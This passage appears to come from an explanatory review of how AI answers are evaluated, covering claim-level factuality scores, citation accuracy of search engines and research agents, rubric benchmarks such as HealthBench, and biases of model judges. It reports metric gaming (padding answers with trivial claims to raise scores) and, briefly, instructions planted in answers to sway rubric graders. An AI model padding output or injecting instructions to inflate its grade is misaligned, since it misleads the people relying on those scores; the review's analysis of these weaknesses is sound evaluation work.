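Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version. A model splits the answer into separate facts, a search program finds related Wikipedia passages, and a model uses those passages to label each fact true or false. For each of the three systems tested, some version of this procedure came within two percentage points of the human score, but the version that was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT was off by 9.9 for Perplexity. The version that labeled individual facts most accurately did not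 always have the closest average score, because its mistakes mostly went in one direction and did not cancel out.

### Padding an answer with trivial claims

Suppose an answer about leftover rice makes ten claims and sources support seven of them, for a score of 70%. The model then adds "Rice is a food", "People eat rice" and eight more claims like these. Sources now support 17 of 20 claims, so the score rises to 85%, even though the three unsupported claims are still there and the reader has learned nothing new.

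*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a biography could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. It reports that models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements easily scored over 80%.

A 2024 method by Wei and colleagues, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), adds a term that depends on how much an answer says. As Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) describe it in *VERISCORE*, SAFE has a model split an answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, and discard irrelevant ones. It then searches Google for evidence and decides whether the results support each claim. With S supported claims out of N, the score is:

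precision P = S / N

recall R = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. The table uses K = 20.

| Answer about rice | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe claim | 1 of 1 | 100% | 5% | 10% |
| The original answer | 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% | 47% |
| With ten trivial claims added | 17 of 20 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
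| With twenty trivial claims added | 27 of 30 | 90% | 100% | 95% |

The recall term stops a model from getting a high score by making one safe claim. It also limits how much length can raise the score, since recall stops rising once an answer has K supported claims. Below that limit, however, each trivial claim raises both precision and recall, so padding increases the score more than it did under FActScore. SAFE's relevance check may remove some padding, but Song and colleagues found that it also removes claims worth checking.

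The score depends heavily on K. In *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 with K set to 64 and 66.4 with K set to 178. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers, so a model's score can fall just because the other models' answers contain more claims.

Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to filter the claims before scoring them. They start with a list H of things that are true of almost any subject of that kind, such as "this person exists", and weight each claim c by how surprising it would be to someone who knew only H:

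weight(c) = −log P(c given H)

A claim that is certain given H has a weight of 0, and one with a 1% chance of being true has a weight of about 4.6. The filter selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim follows from another. It would keep "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission" and drop "Michael Collins was a pilot", which follows from it. It should also discard the ten trivial claims about rice and bring the score back to 70%. But it would keep a surprising but useless claim, such as an obscure detail about rice farming, unless it also checked relevance.

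### Errors in splitting and searching

Splitting an answer into claims can distort it. Song and colleagues give an example in which SAFE split one description of a museum into four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. The last two overlap, so a mistake about the museum's quality would count twice. FActScore's splitter produced the claim "His notable film credits include The Game", which nobody can check without knowing who "his" refers to.

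If an answer is split too little, a checker may receive several statements as one claim and accept them all on evidence for only some of them, according to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026). *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that finer splitting improved fact-checking when each small claim came with its own evidence, but could make no difference or do harm when the evidence was only loosely matched to the claims.

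Models may rarely make outright mistakes when they split simple answers into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 others needed context to make sense. These were factual answers of the kind FActScore uses, which are easier to split than an argument.

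The search for evidence is probably a bigger source of error. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and left 42% undecided. One undecided claim mentioned a "systematic review" on nicotine without identifying the review. Song and colleagues' own score, VeriScore, counts undecided claims as unsupported, so 144 of the 320 claims would be unsupported, although the evidence contradicted only nine. The share of unsupported claims is therefore not an error rate, because it includes many claims that the search failed to settle.

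### Citations in early AI search engines

When an answer has citations, the checker knows where to look. In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang tested four search engines that wrote answers with citations (*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, 2023). They sent each engine 1,450 queries, including old Google searches, new Reddit questions and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four trained crowd workers judged the answers using the "according to" test from AIS.

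The researchers measured the share of sentences fully supported by their citations, and the share of citations that supported their sentence. An engine could do well on the first measure by citing hundreds of pages for every sentence, but it would then do badly on the second. Workers also rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Engine | Sentences fully supported | Citations that support their sentence | Perceived usefulness |
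|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. YouChat's answers seemed the most useful, even though citations fully supported one in nine of its sentences.

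Liu, Zhang and Liang report a correlation of −0.96 between citation accuracy and perceived usefulness. The averages for the four engines give the same figure, so the correlation is based on four data points, and the usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3. This is weak evidence that more accurate citations generally make answers seem less useful.

Bing Chat often copied or closely paraphrased its sources, which plausibly explains why its citations were accurate even when the copied text didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. Its citations supported those statements, but a reader would have learned little about society from them.

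### Citation accuracy in 2025 and 2026

AI research agents now run dozens of searches and write long reports with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents. A program paired each sentence with its citations and checked that the links worked. A language model then judged whether each cited page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence. The table shows four of the models.

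| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A linked page often doesn't support the sentence it is cited for, though a reader who skims the page would usually find nothing wrong. Relevance is an easy test to pass, like the mismatched control in the RECOM study.

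Some of the failures may be due to how the program paired sentences with citations. If a passage had a citation only at the end, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the citation was meant to support only some of them. The judge also marked uncertain cases as failures. The paper describes 130 questions, but the models' reported success rates are all multiples of 1/30, so each model may have answered only about 30 of them.

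More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models mix up facts when combining too many sources. Agents that search more may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

Other studies report very different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark but tested different models and used different rules for matching sentences to citations. On DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks with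 written scoring criteria, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

Scoring whole responses also gives very different results from scoring individual statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which 50% to 90% of seven models' responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. These results are compatible because a response is fully supported only if every statement in it is. If each statement independently has a 70% chance of being supported, a five-statement response has only a 17% chance of being fully supported.

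Google displays AI Overviews above its search results, so many people see AI answers without choosing to use a research agent. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined about 24,000 statements from AI Overviews on medical questions. About half could be checked against a citation, and a further 21% were factual statements with no citation. The researchers used an automatic checker and corrected its results because it was stricter than people. They estimated that citations supported 56.7% of the statements that could be checked. The share falls to about 40% when the uncited factual statements are included.

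One remedy is to make models quote their sources. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), GPT-5.4 attached a word-for-word quotation from the source to 98.3% of its clinical claims, compared with 97.9% for Claude Opus 5 and 34.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. A computer can easily check that a quotation is genuine, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

### Audits by journalists and fact-checkers

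Professionals can catch errors that an automatic comparison with one page would miss. The BBC had journalists review chatbots' answers about the news and found problems in 51% of them, according to Tech.co's *Study: Half of AI Answers About News Contain 'Significant Issues'* (2025). A fifth of the answers contained clear factual errors, and more than a tenth included quotations wrongly attributed to BBC articles, which BBC journalists are especially well placed to notice.

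In a larger audit that followed in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which coordinated the audit, reports in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) that the assistants routinely misrepresented the news, regardless of language or country.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate and reliable, and none repeated the central false claims about the more sensitive topics. But some presented outdated information as current, and others applied the rules of one part of the United Kingdom to all of it.

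Asking every day showed how much a chatbot's answers changed and made it possible to spot answers that had once been right.

### Supported, true and reasonable

AIS and FActScore deliberately measure whether a chosen source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. An answer that accurately cites propaganda would therefore pass, which matters in cases like the one Euronews reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (July 2026).

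An answer is more likely to be correct when its citations support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians judged whether the citations of an AI assistant called CORA supported its answers to medical questions. The final answer was correct in 87.7% of cases where most of the physicians found at least one supporting citation, and in 65.5% of cases where they did not. About one in eight answers with a supporting citation was therefore still wrong. The citations may not have caused the difference in accuracy, because easy questions may also be easier to find sources for.

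An answer can also contain only supported facts but leave out important ones, which FActScore doesn't penalise. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that says she was queen and that she lost her place in the line of succession, but not how she regained it.

Measuring omissions requires a list of what a good answer should contain. Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, calculate:

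recall = reference facts that the answer covers / all reference facts

In one example, the reference lists four film directors: Fellini, Godard, Ingmar Bergman and Boleslawski. The model's answer describes Fellini by a nickname and spells Boleslawski differently, but both count. It mentions Godard only as an influence on someone else, and the Bergman it describes is Ingmar's son, so neither counts. Recall is therefore 2/4, or 50%. Matching names would also give 50%, but it would credit Godard and Bergman instead of Fellini and Boleslawski.

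This kind of recall measures completeness better than SAFE's, which counts only supported claims. But someone has to write the list, and the formula weights every item equally, so an answer about rice that omitted the warning not to eat it could still score 90%.

A bad inference can make an answer unreasonable even when sources support every fact in it. Suppose a chatbot says, "Thorough reheating kills bacteria. Fried rice is a good way to use leftovers. So fry last night's rice and enjoy it." A source could support each of the first two sentences, but the advice is dangerous because some bacteria that grow in cooked rice leave behind a toxin that survives reheating. The reply would still score 100% if advice is left out when the answer is split into claims.

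*The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a related failure, in which each piece of evidence seems to support a claim but missing context invalidates the claim. Its method compares the evidence with the whole claim instead of fragments, which helps when splitting the claim has removed context. The method can still miss half-truths, because the missing context may not be in the evidence.

### Advice, opinion and argument

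Song and colleagues' method skips advice, fiction and opinions because a search can't verify them, so the amount it checks depends on the task. Their splitter found about two checkable claims per sentence in biographies but only 0.03 in creative stories. When an answer contains few checkable claims, a high score covers only a small part of it, so the number of claims should appear beside the score.

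Advice often depends on facts that can be checked. Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked chatbots whether travellers need insurance. ChatGPT said it was compulsory for visits to Europe's Schengen countries. This is false for UK residents, who don't need a visa. Buying insurance may still be good advice, but the legal claim supporting it is wrong.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) splits clinical answers into claims and separates those about medicine, which a checker can look up, from those about the particular patient, which it can't. Likewise, in the rice question, a checker can look up how long cooked food keeps at room temperature, but only the person asking knows how long the rice was out. Whether to throw the rice away depends on both, and on how much risk that person is willing to take.

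A checker can establish who holds an opinion, but that doesn't settle whether the opinion is right. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity and found that five were subjective. In one, Perplexity had copied a journalist's praise of the actor Chadwick Boseman, which Wikipedia presented as a quotation, and stated it as fact. "A journalist wrote that his achievements were heroic" would have been supported.

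Arguments are the hardest to split, because their main point is often how the claims are connected. Song and colleagues cite the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct instead of political disagreement. A checker can easily confirm that Congress impeached Johnson. Whether the case set that precedent depends on how later politicians understood it, and a source that supports the claim may be one historian's interpretation.

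## Rubrics and language models as graders

When checking sources isn't enough to evaluate an answer, as with much advice and argument, someone who understands the subject has to judge it. Experts are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a *model judge*, a language model that scores answers and can grade thousands of them in a few hours.

### What goes into a judge's prompt

A judge's prompt usually contains the question, the answer, instructions on what to look for, and a format for the verdict. It may also include a source text, a reference answer or a rubric.

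*Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) includes a simple grading prompt written for GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The prompt contained a text and some answered questions about it. The model had to rate each answer from 0 ("completely wrong") to 5 ("completely correct"), with a short description of each step in between. The researchers then multiplied the rating by 20, giving a score from 0 to 100.

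The researchers described six steps in words because models told only to score from 0 to 100 often gave nothing but 0 or 100. Some models also used a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers multiplied those scores by 100, which is a sensible guess, though a 1 could also have meant 1 out of 100.

A judge can also compare answers in pairs instead of scoring each one. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of ways to grade written legal answers, describes an experiment in which practising lawyers graded answers of three known quality levels. The lawyers' ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true order when they compared answers in pairs, but 0.15 when they scored them with a rubric. GPT-5.4 also matched the lawyers' rankings better by comparing answers (0.38) than by scoring them (0.20).

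The experiment probably overstates how well comparisons work. Its answers came from a model prompted to write at each level of quality, so the better answers were better in every respect. Real answers more often differ in which issues they cover well, and a rubric can record those differences. A preference alone also gives the writer no reasons for the judgment.

### With and without a reference answer

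A judge without a reference answer must rely on its own knowledge. Nagl cites research in which such judges agreed with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. A judge is therefore likely to credit a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake.

Having a source text doesn't always prevent this. In one of Šindelář and Bojar's examples, the text was a fact-check that found a Czech politician's statement to be true. The question asked which of several statements the text was about, and whether that statement was true. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave 100 out of 100 to both the correct answer, "TRUE, SECTION C", and the incorrect answer, "FALSE, SECTION C".

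A reference answer reduces such errors but causes others, because a list of accepted answers is rarely complete. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested graders on 998 short factual answers. People looked up the facts for 400 of them, and the researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers the original dataset marked wrong were correct.

Their own grader, FactForm, also looks up evidence. A model writes search queries from the question alone and turns the Wikipedia passages it finds into a short note. A judge then fills in a fixed form that records whether the answer matches the reference list and, if not, whether the note supports it. A program converts the form into a score. Because the queries are written without the answer, a wrong answer can't bias the search towards passages that support it.

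| Grader | Average score for wrong answers | Average marks lost by correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference list | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Yes-or-no judge with the reference list | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| Five-point judge with the reference list | 7.1% | 16.1% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

FactForm graded correct answers the most fairly, and its scores varied slightly less between runs than the other judges' did. But it gave wrong answers more credit than the yes-or-no judge did, so the yes-or-no judge would be the better choice when crediting a false answer does more harm than rejecting a true one.

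Some judges are allowed to reply "cannot judge" instead of grading an answer. In earlier versions of the grader, 79% to 89% of the answers that received this verdict were correct, so leaving them out of the results would make a model look worse than it is.

### HealthBench

Short factual answers can be checked against a list of reference answers, but a reply to a worried patient can be good in many ways. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, uses rubrics instead. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric, and was built with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, or about ten per conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

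A judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, yes or no. Each criterion carries points, and those that describe faults carry negative points. The score is:

score = points for all criteria met / maximum possible points

Many of the criteria in these rubrics describe content that an answer should avoid. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's criteria to grade Google's AI Overviews, and about 30% of the 41,180 criteria it applied were of this kind.

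Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they ate rice left out overnight and have been vomiting for two hours. The chatbot replies: "Take small, frequent sips of water. It should pass within a day. See a doctor if it gets worse. Next time, reheat the rice until it steams and it will be safe." The rubric below is invented but works in the same way.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|
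| Recommends small, frequent sips of fluid | 7 | yes | 7 |
| Names two specific signs that call for medical help | 8 | no | 0 |
| Says that the illness usually passes within a day | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Mentions that babies and frail people are at greater risk | 2 | no | 0 |
| Says that reheating makes such rice safe | −6 | yes | −6 |

The maximum is 7 + 8 + 3 + 2 = 20, and the reply scores 4, or 20%. Without its last sentence it would score 50%.

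The score depends heavily on how strictly the judge reads the second criterion. If the judge accepts "see a doctor if it gets worse" as naming the signs, the score rises from 20% to 60%. The total can also hide a dangerous error. A reply that met all four good criteria but still said reheating makes the rice safe would score 14/20, or 70%, although following it could make the reader ill again.

Nagl describes a Polish study in which a language model grader was given an exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave three model-written court judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. One remedy is to define in advance which errors fail an answer outright, though nobody has tested whether that would have caught the errors in these judgments.

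### How GPT-4.1 compares with physicians

OpenAI checked its judge against physicians' verdicts on 34 *consensus criteria*, which recur across many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed these data, which contain 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases. A case is one answer checked against one criterion, usually by two physicians.

*Macro F1* measures how well the judge agrees with the physician. The F1 for "met" combines the fraction of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physician agrees with and the fraction of the physician's "met" verdicts that the judge also gives. A second F1 does the same for "not met", and macro F1 is the average of the two. Physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always said "met" would have an F1 of 0.87 for "met" but 0 for "not met", and a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

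GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the comparison on 3,000 of the examples and found scores of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians and 0.681 among physicians. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another.

Agreement between physicians is a modest standard, because they disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases. Two people who each marked criteria as "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree on about 35%, so the physicians' chance-corrected agreement is only around 0.36. The data also cover only 34 criteria, a tiny fraction of the total, so they don't measure how well the judge applies the tens of thousands that physicians wrote for particular conversations.

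Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences between individual physicians explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few harsh or lenient physicians were not the cause. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on neither. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Test designers could therefore reduce disagreement by supplying missing details, but only slightly, because such gaps explained about 3% of the variation.

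### What HealthBench Professional changed

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026, alongside a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that the benchmark covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, with conversations written by physicians and several levels of physician scoring. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples come from doctors trying to make models fail, and that the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5.

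GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in the clinicians' version of ChatGPT and 48.1 without it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

The scoring might explain the doctors' low score. The choice of examples can't easily explain it, since the difficult ones were chosen to be hard for models. Rubrics give points for what an answer mentions, so a busy doctor who habitually leaves out the obvious loses points. A doctor might tell the patient with food poisoning to sip water and call back if there is blood. That advice is defensible but would score 7 out of 20 on the rubric above. OpenAI also designed both the test and the product that scored highest. None of this makes the result wrong, but the scores, 59.0 against 43.7, measure how well the answers met the criteria, which may not match the quality of care.

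### The case for rubrics

Nagl considers rubrics the best default for grading legal answers because people can audit them, even though comparisons can rank answers more accurately. Anyone can read the standard, check how the grader applied it to a particular answer, and challenge a single verdict. This matters under German examination law, which entitles students to the main reasons for their grade.

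Human graders also agree more when they use rubrics. When 15 or 16 people graded the same German mock exams with a model solution but no points scheme, the highest and lowest grades for an exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale of 0 to 18. In another study, the spread was 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one.

Task-specific criteria often help model judges too. When GPT-5 graded two sets of German law exams, giving it both a sample solution and a grading scheme raised its agreement with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 on one set and from 0.58 to 0.91 on the other, which had only 16 exams. These figures are weighted kappas, which treat near misses as partial agreement. However, the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement.

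A rubric can be unfair to a reasonable answer that takes a different route from the one it expects. Nagl gives an example in which the answer to question A, worth four points, determines whether question B, worth six, arises. A student who defensibly argues that it doesn't has nothing to write about B. Marking the student out of ten gives at most 40%, while marking out of four allows full marks for less work. Nagl concludes that the examiner has to set a rule for such cases, and that answers taking a route nobody foresaw should go to a human grader.

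He doesn't think model judges are ready to grade exams alone. The evidence supports using them for feedback and benchmarks, and as assistants to an examiner who reads every exam. He proposes safeguards including a quotation to support each verdict and a program to add up the points, because models make mistakes when adding.

### Raters who disagree about the criteria

The argument that people can check each verdict is weaker if they disagree on the verdicts. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) examined 631 German students' written answers to four economics and four medical tasks. Two to five trained raters had scored each answer with rubrics. Their agreement was at least tentatively acceptable (a Krippendorff's alpha of roughly 0.67 or higher) on only 5 of 31 economics criteria and 32 of 72 medical ones.

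The economics result is worse than it looks, because none of the 23 criteria on the content of the answer, such as whether it is coherent or reaches a clear conclusion, reached the threshold. Of the five criteria that did, three concern whether the student made a serious attempt and two are total scores.

| Criterion | Task | Alpha | Answers on which all raters agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches a clear conclusion | Economics: nudging people to save energy | 0.04 | 29% |
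| How many arguments it makes | Economics: a pilots' strike | 0.39 | 11% |
| Made a serious attempt | Economics: a pilots' strike | 0.15 | 93% |
| One of the treatment criteria | Medicine: breathing problems on Everest | 0.97 | 98% |

Some of the low figures exaggerate how much the raters disagreed. Nearly every student made a serious attempt at the pilots' strike task, so a few disagreements were enough to lower alpha to 0.15. But there is no similar explanation for the conclusion criterion, on which all the raters agreed for only 29% of the answers.

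Results were better in medicine, probably because many medical criteria concern whether the answer mentions a particular symptom, test or treatment. Coherence was difficult in both subjects. A rubric makes a vague judgement checkable only if its criteria specify what to look for.

The total scores were more reliable, with alphas of 0.57 to 0.75 across the eight tasks, because disagreements about individual criteria partly cancelled out. This is a problem for Nagl's argument because, although the totals are fairly stable, the reasons given for them, which are what a student would challenge, often depend on the rater. But the separate criteria let Baumartz and colleagues trace the trouble with conclusions to one rater, which they couldn't have done with only an overall grade. Making disagreement visible in this way is a good reason to use rubrics, even though they don't remove it.

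Baumartz and colleagues also found that, for 91 of the 103 criteria, they could replace one human rater with a model without lowering the group's agreement. But they counted a criterion as a success if any combination of model and prompt worked in place of any rater. They tried 523 combinations of model, prompt and task, and only 14.6% of the replacements avoided lowering agreement. Selecting the successful combinations from so many attempts makes them look better than they would on new answers. Replacing a rater with a model was also less likely to lower agreement where the human raters already disagreed.

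### Do judges notice senseless answers?

The Sensemaking task run by Šindelář and Bojar, part of a set of shared tests for language models called ELOQUENT, tested how judges respond to nonsense. It imitated a classroom, with some systems writing questions about a text, some answering them, and others grading the answers from 0 to 100. The texts ranged from biology textbooks to fact-checks of Czech politicians.

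The researchers then damaged some of the material. They replaced answers with answers to other questions, about the same section of text where possible, shuffled the words of answers, or swapped the text for an unrelated one. They also shuffled the words of questions, or replaced questions with random text or with questions from different material. A good judge should score most of the damaged examples close to 0.

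| What the judge graded | Gemma 3 27B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered material | 82.9 | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| Swapped answers and damaged questions (two tests) | 59.4 and 67.4 | 57.7 and 58.8 | 26.4 and 49.4 |
| Shuffled answers or unrelated texts | 32.9 | 55.4 | 13.3 |

The middle row gives two scores for each judge because the paper's text and table captions differ on which scores belong to the swapped answers and which to the damaged questions. Either way, Gemma gave swapped answers an average of at least 59, and none of the judges gave them an average near 0.

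Mistral scored damaged answers only slightly lower on average than unaltered ones. Its scores had a standard deviation of 48 to 50, almost the largest possible on a 100-point scale, so it must have given nearly every answer either 0 or 100. In effect, it passed about 62% of unaltered answers and 55% to 59% of damaged ones.

Some high scores for damaged questions are deserved. In one case, the text was about the Czech Pirate Party's election committee and the question was about making insulin with bacteria. One system replied that the text didn't contain the answer, and Gemma rightly gave that reply 100. Another system explained how insulin is made without using the text, and Gemma gave it 95, even though the task was to answer from the text.

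Šindelář and Bojar suspect that the judges give high scores to answers that are on the right topic, even when they aren't correct. One team's system gave raw passages from the text as its reference answers. These passages averaged 70, about the same as the answers written by the team's other system (68), although they didn't address the question in the form it was asked. Cosine similarity can also be high for an answer that is on topic but wrong.

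These were small models, and most of the systems in the task did little or no reasoning before answering. Stronger judges would probably reject shuffled words, but swapped answers from the same section are harder to spot, and the results don't show how well a leading model from late 2026 would do. Anyone who uses a judge can easily test it by running a mismatched control and checking that the scores drop sharply.

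### Length, order and a liking for model-written text

Model judges also respond to features unrelated to quality. According to Nagl's review, they favor long answers, are sensitive to the order in which they see two answers, give scores that drift between runs, and follow instructions hidden in the text. In one study the review cites, 56.9% of attacks that planted instructions in an answer succeeded against rubric-based graders. Replies with no content have sometimes scored well too.

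Comparing a model judge with human graders may not reveal that the model favors longer answers, because human graders favor them too. Nagl cites evidence that law students' grades rise with the length of their answers. RECOM's judges also rated longer answers as more relevant. A better test is to pad an answer without adding information and check whether its score rises.

Bias from the order of the answers is easier to correct than bias from their length. Suppose two answers are equally good and a judge picks the first one it reads 70% of the time. Answer A wins 70% of the comparisons if it always comes first, but 50% if each answer comes first half the time. Swapping the order doesn't correct length bias, because an answer is just as long in second place.

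Self-preference, which Epoch AI noticed in its own tests, is harder to measure, because a judge model may favor its own output when that output is good. Šindelář and Bojar say that, in their experience, model judges tend to rate other models' output above people's. They had GPT-4.1 mini rank sets of exam questions from 1 (worst) to 3 (best). Questions from the smaller GPT-4.1 nano averaged 2.69, compared with 2.15 for questions written by the material's creators.

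To check for bias toward OpenAI's models, the researchers repeated the ranking with a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The averages were 2.55 and 2.17, so that bias can't explain much of the gap. A general bias toward model-written text could, since Gemini might share it. But when the researchers corrected some of GPT-4.1 mini's rankings by hand, the creators' questions did worse. Starting from the judge's rankings may have influenced the researchers' corrections, but GPT-4.1 nano's questions may also have been better for studying.

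### What agreement means when experts disagree

Model judges sometimes agree with experts more than the experts agree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to compare research reports that AI systems had written. To check its judgments, they recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise, and had a different group of five compare each of ten pairs of reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

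This may look as if the judge is better than an expert, but a little arithmetic gives another explanation. Suppose that 70% of experts would prefer one report in every pair. Two experts chosen at random agree if both prefer it or both prefer the other:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

A judge that always picked the more popular report would match 70% of individual experts' choices. A judge could therefore score about 68% just by siding with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. GPT-5.5 chose the majority's report in eight of the ten pairs. The result is also uncertain because there were only ten pairs, and the 95% confidence interval, from 54% to 80%, includes the experts' own 58%.

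Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exams in which three examiners read an unclear grading rule differently. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores that fit or nearly fit the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible. Matching the majority is useful for predicting what most experts would say, but it is a problem when a minority has a good case.

Comparisons between judges and people are often uneven as well, because studies tend to compare the judge with the average of several graders but compare the graders with each other one at a time. An average is much more reliable than a single grade. When 17 American law professors graded the same essays in a 1968 study, the reliability of their average grade was 0.96, compared with 0.58 for a single professor's. In the *BenGER* study of German legal answers, the judge's correlation with the average of three graders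 was 0.76, but even BLEU, which only counts shared words, reached 0.70.

A judge may also be good at ranking models but poor at scoring a particular answer. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models explain in one sentence what a speaker meant in each of 712 excerpts from interviews with teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored all the explanations, and trained people rated 60 of them. Across the five models, the judge's scores followed the broad trend of the human ratings but differed considerably in size. On individual excerpts, its scores for correctness and faithfulness were wrong most often when the speaker's meaning was subtle or not literal. Han and colleagues recommend using judges to eliminate weak models and leaving the final assessment to people.

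### Several judges can share one mistake

Some benchmarks, including BullshitBench, which tests models with nonsensical questions, use several judges to offset the mistakes of any one judge. A panel helps more when its members make different mistakes.

Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of yes-or-no verdicts. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two are wrong at once:

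3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

If three judges are each wrong on 20% of answers and their mistakes are independent, taking the majority verdict roughly halves the error rate, and the judges are unanimous on 52% of answers. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, even though the judges are unanimous on every answer. Greater agreement among judges therefore doesn't show that a panel is more accurate.

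Model judges seem to share mistakes. Baumartz and colleagues cite two studies in which models agreed with one another more than human graders agreed among themselves or than the models agreed with people. This could also happen if the models were more consistent than people, so it isn't proof. The 22 judges that followed the majority in the Thai study are stronger evidence of a common tendency, and counting them as 22 separate opinions would be a mistake.

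Šindelář and Bojar considered using disagreement between judges to detect nonsense. When they sorted scores into low, middle and high, pairs of judges chose the same group for 68% to 82% of ordinary answers, but only 43% to 65% of swapped ones. This method would not have detected other kinds of nonsense, however. For answers to questions with shuffled words, agreement was 56% to 85%, about the same as for ordinary answers.

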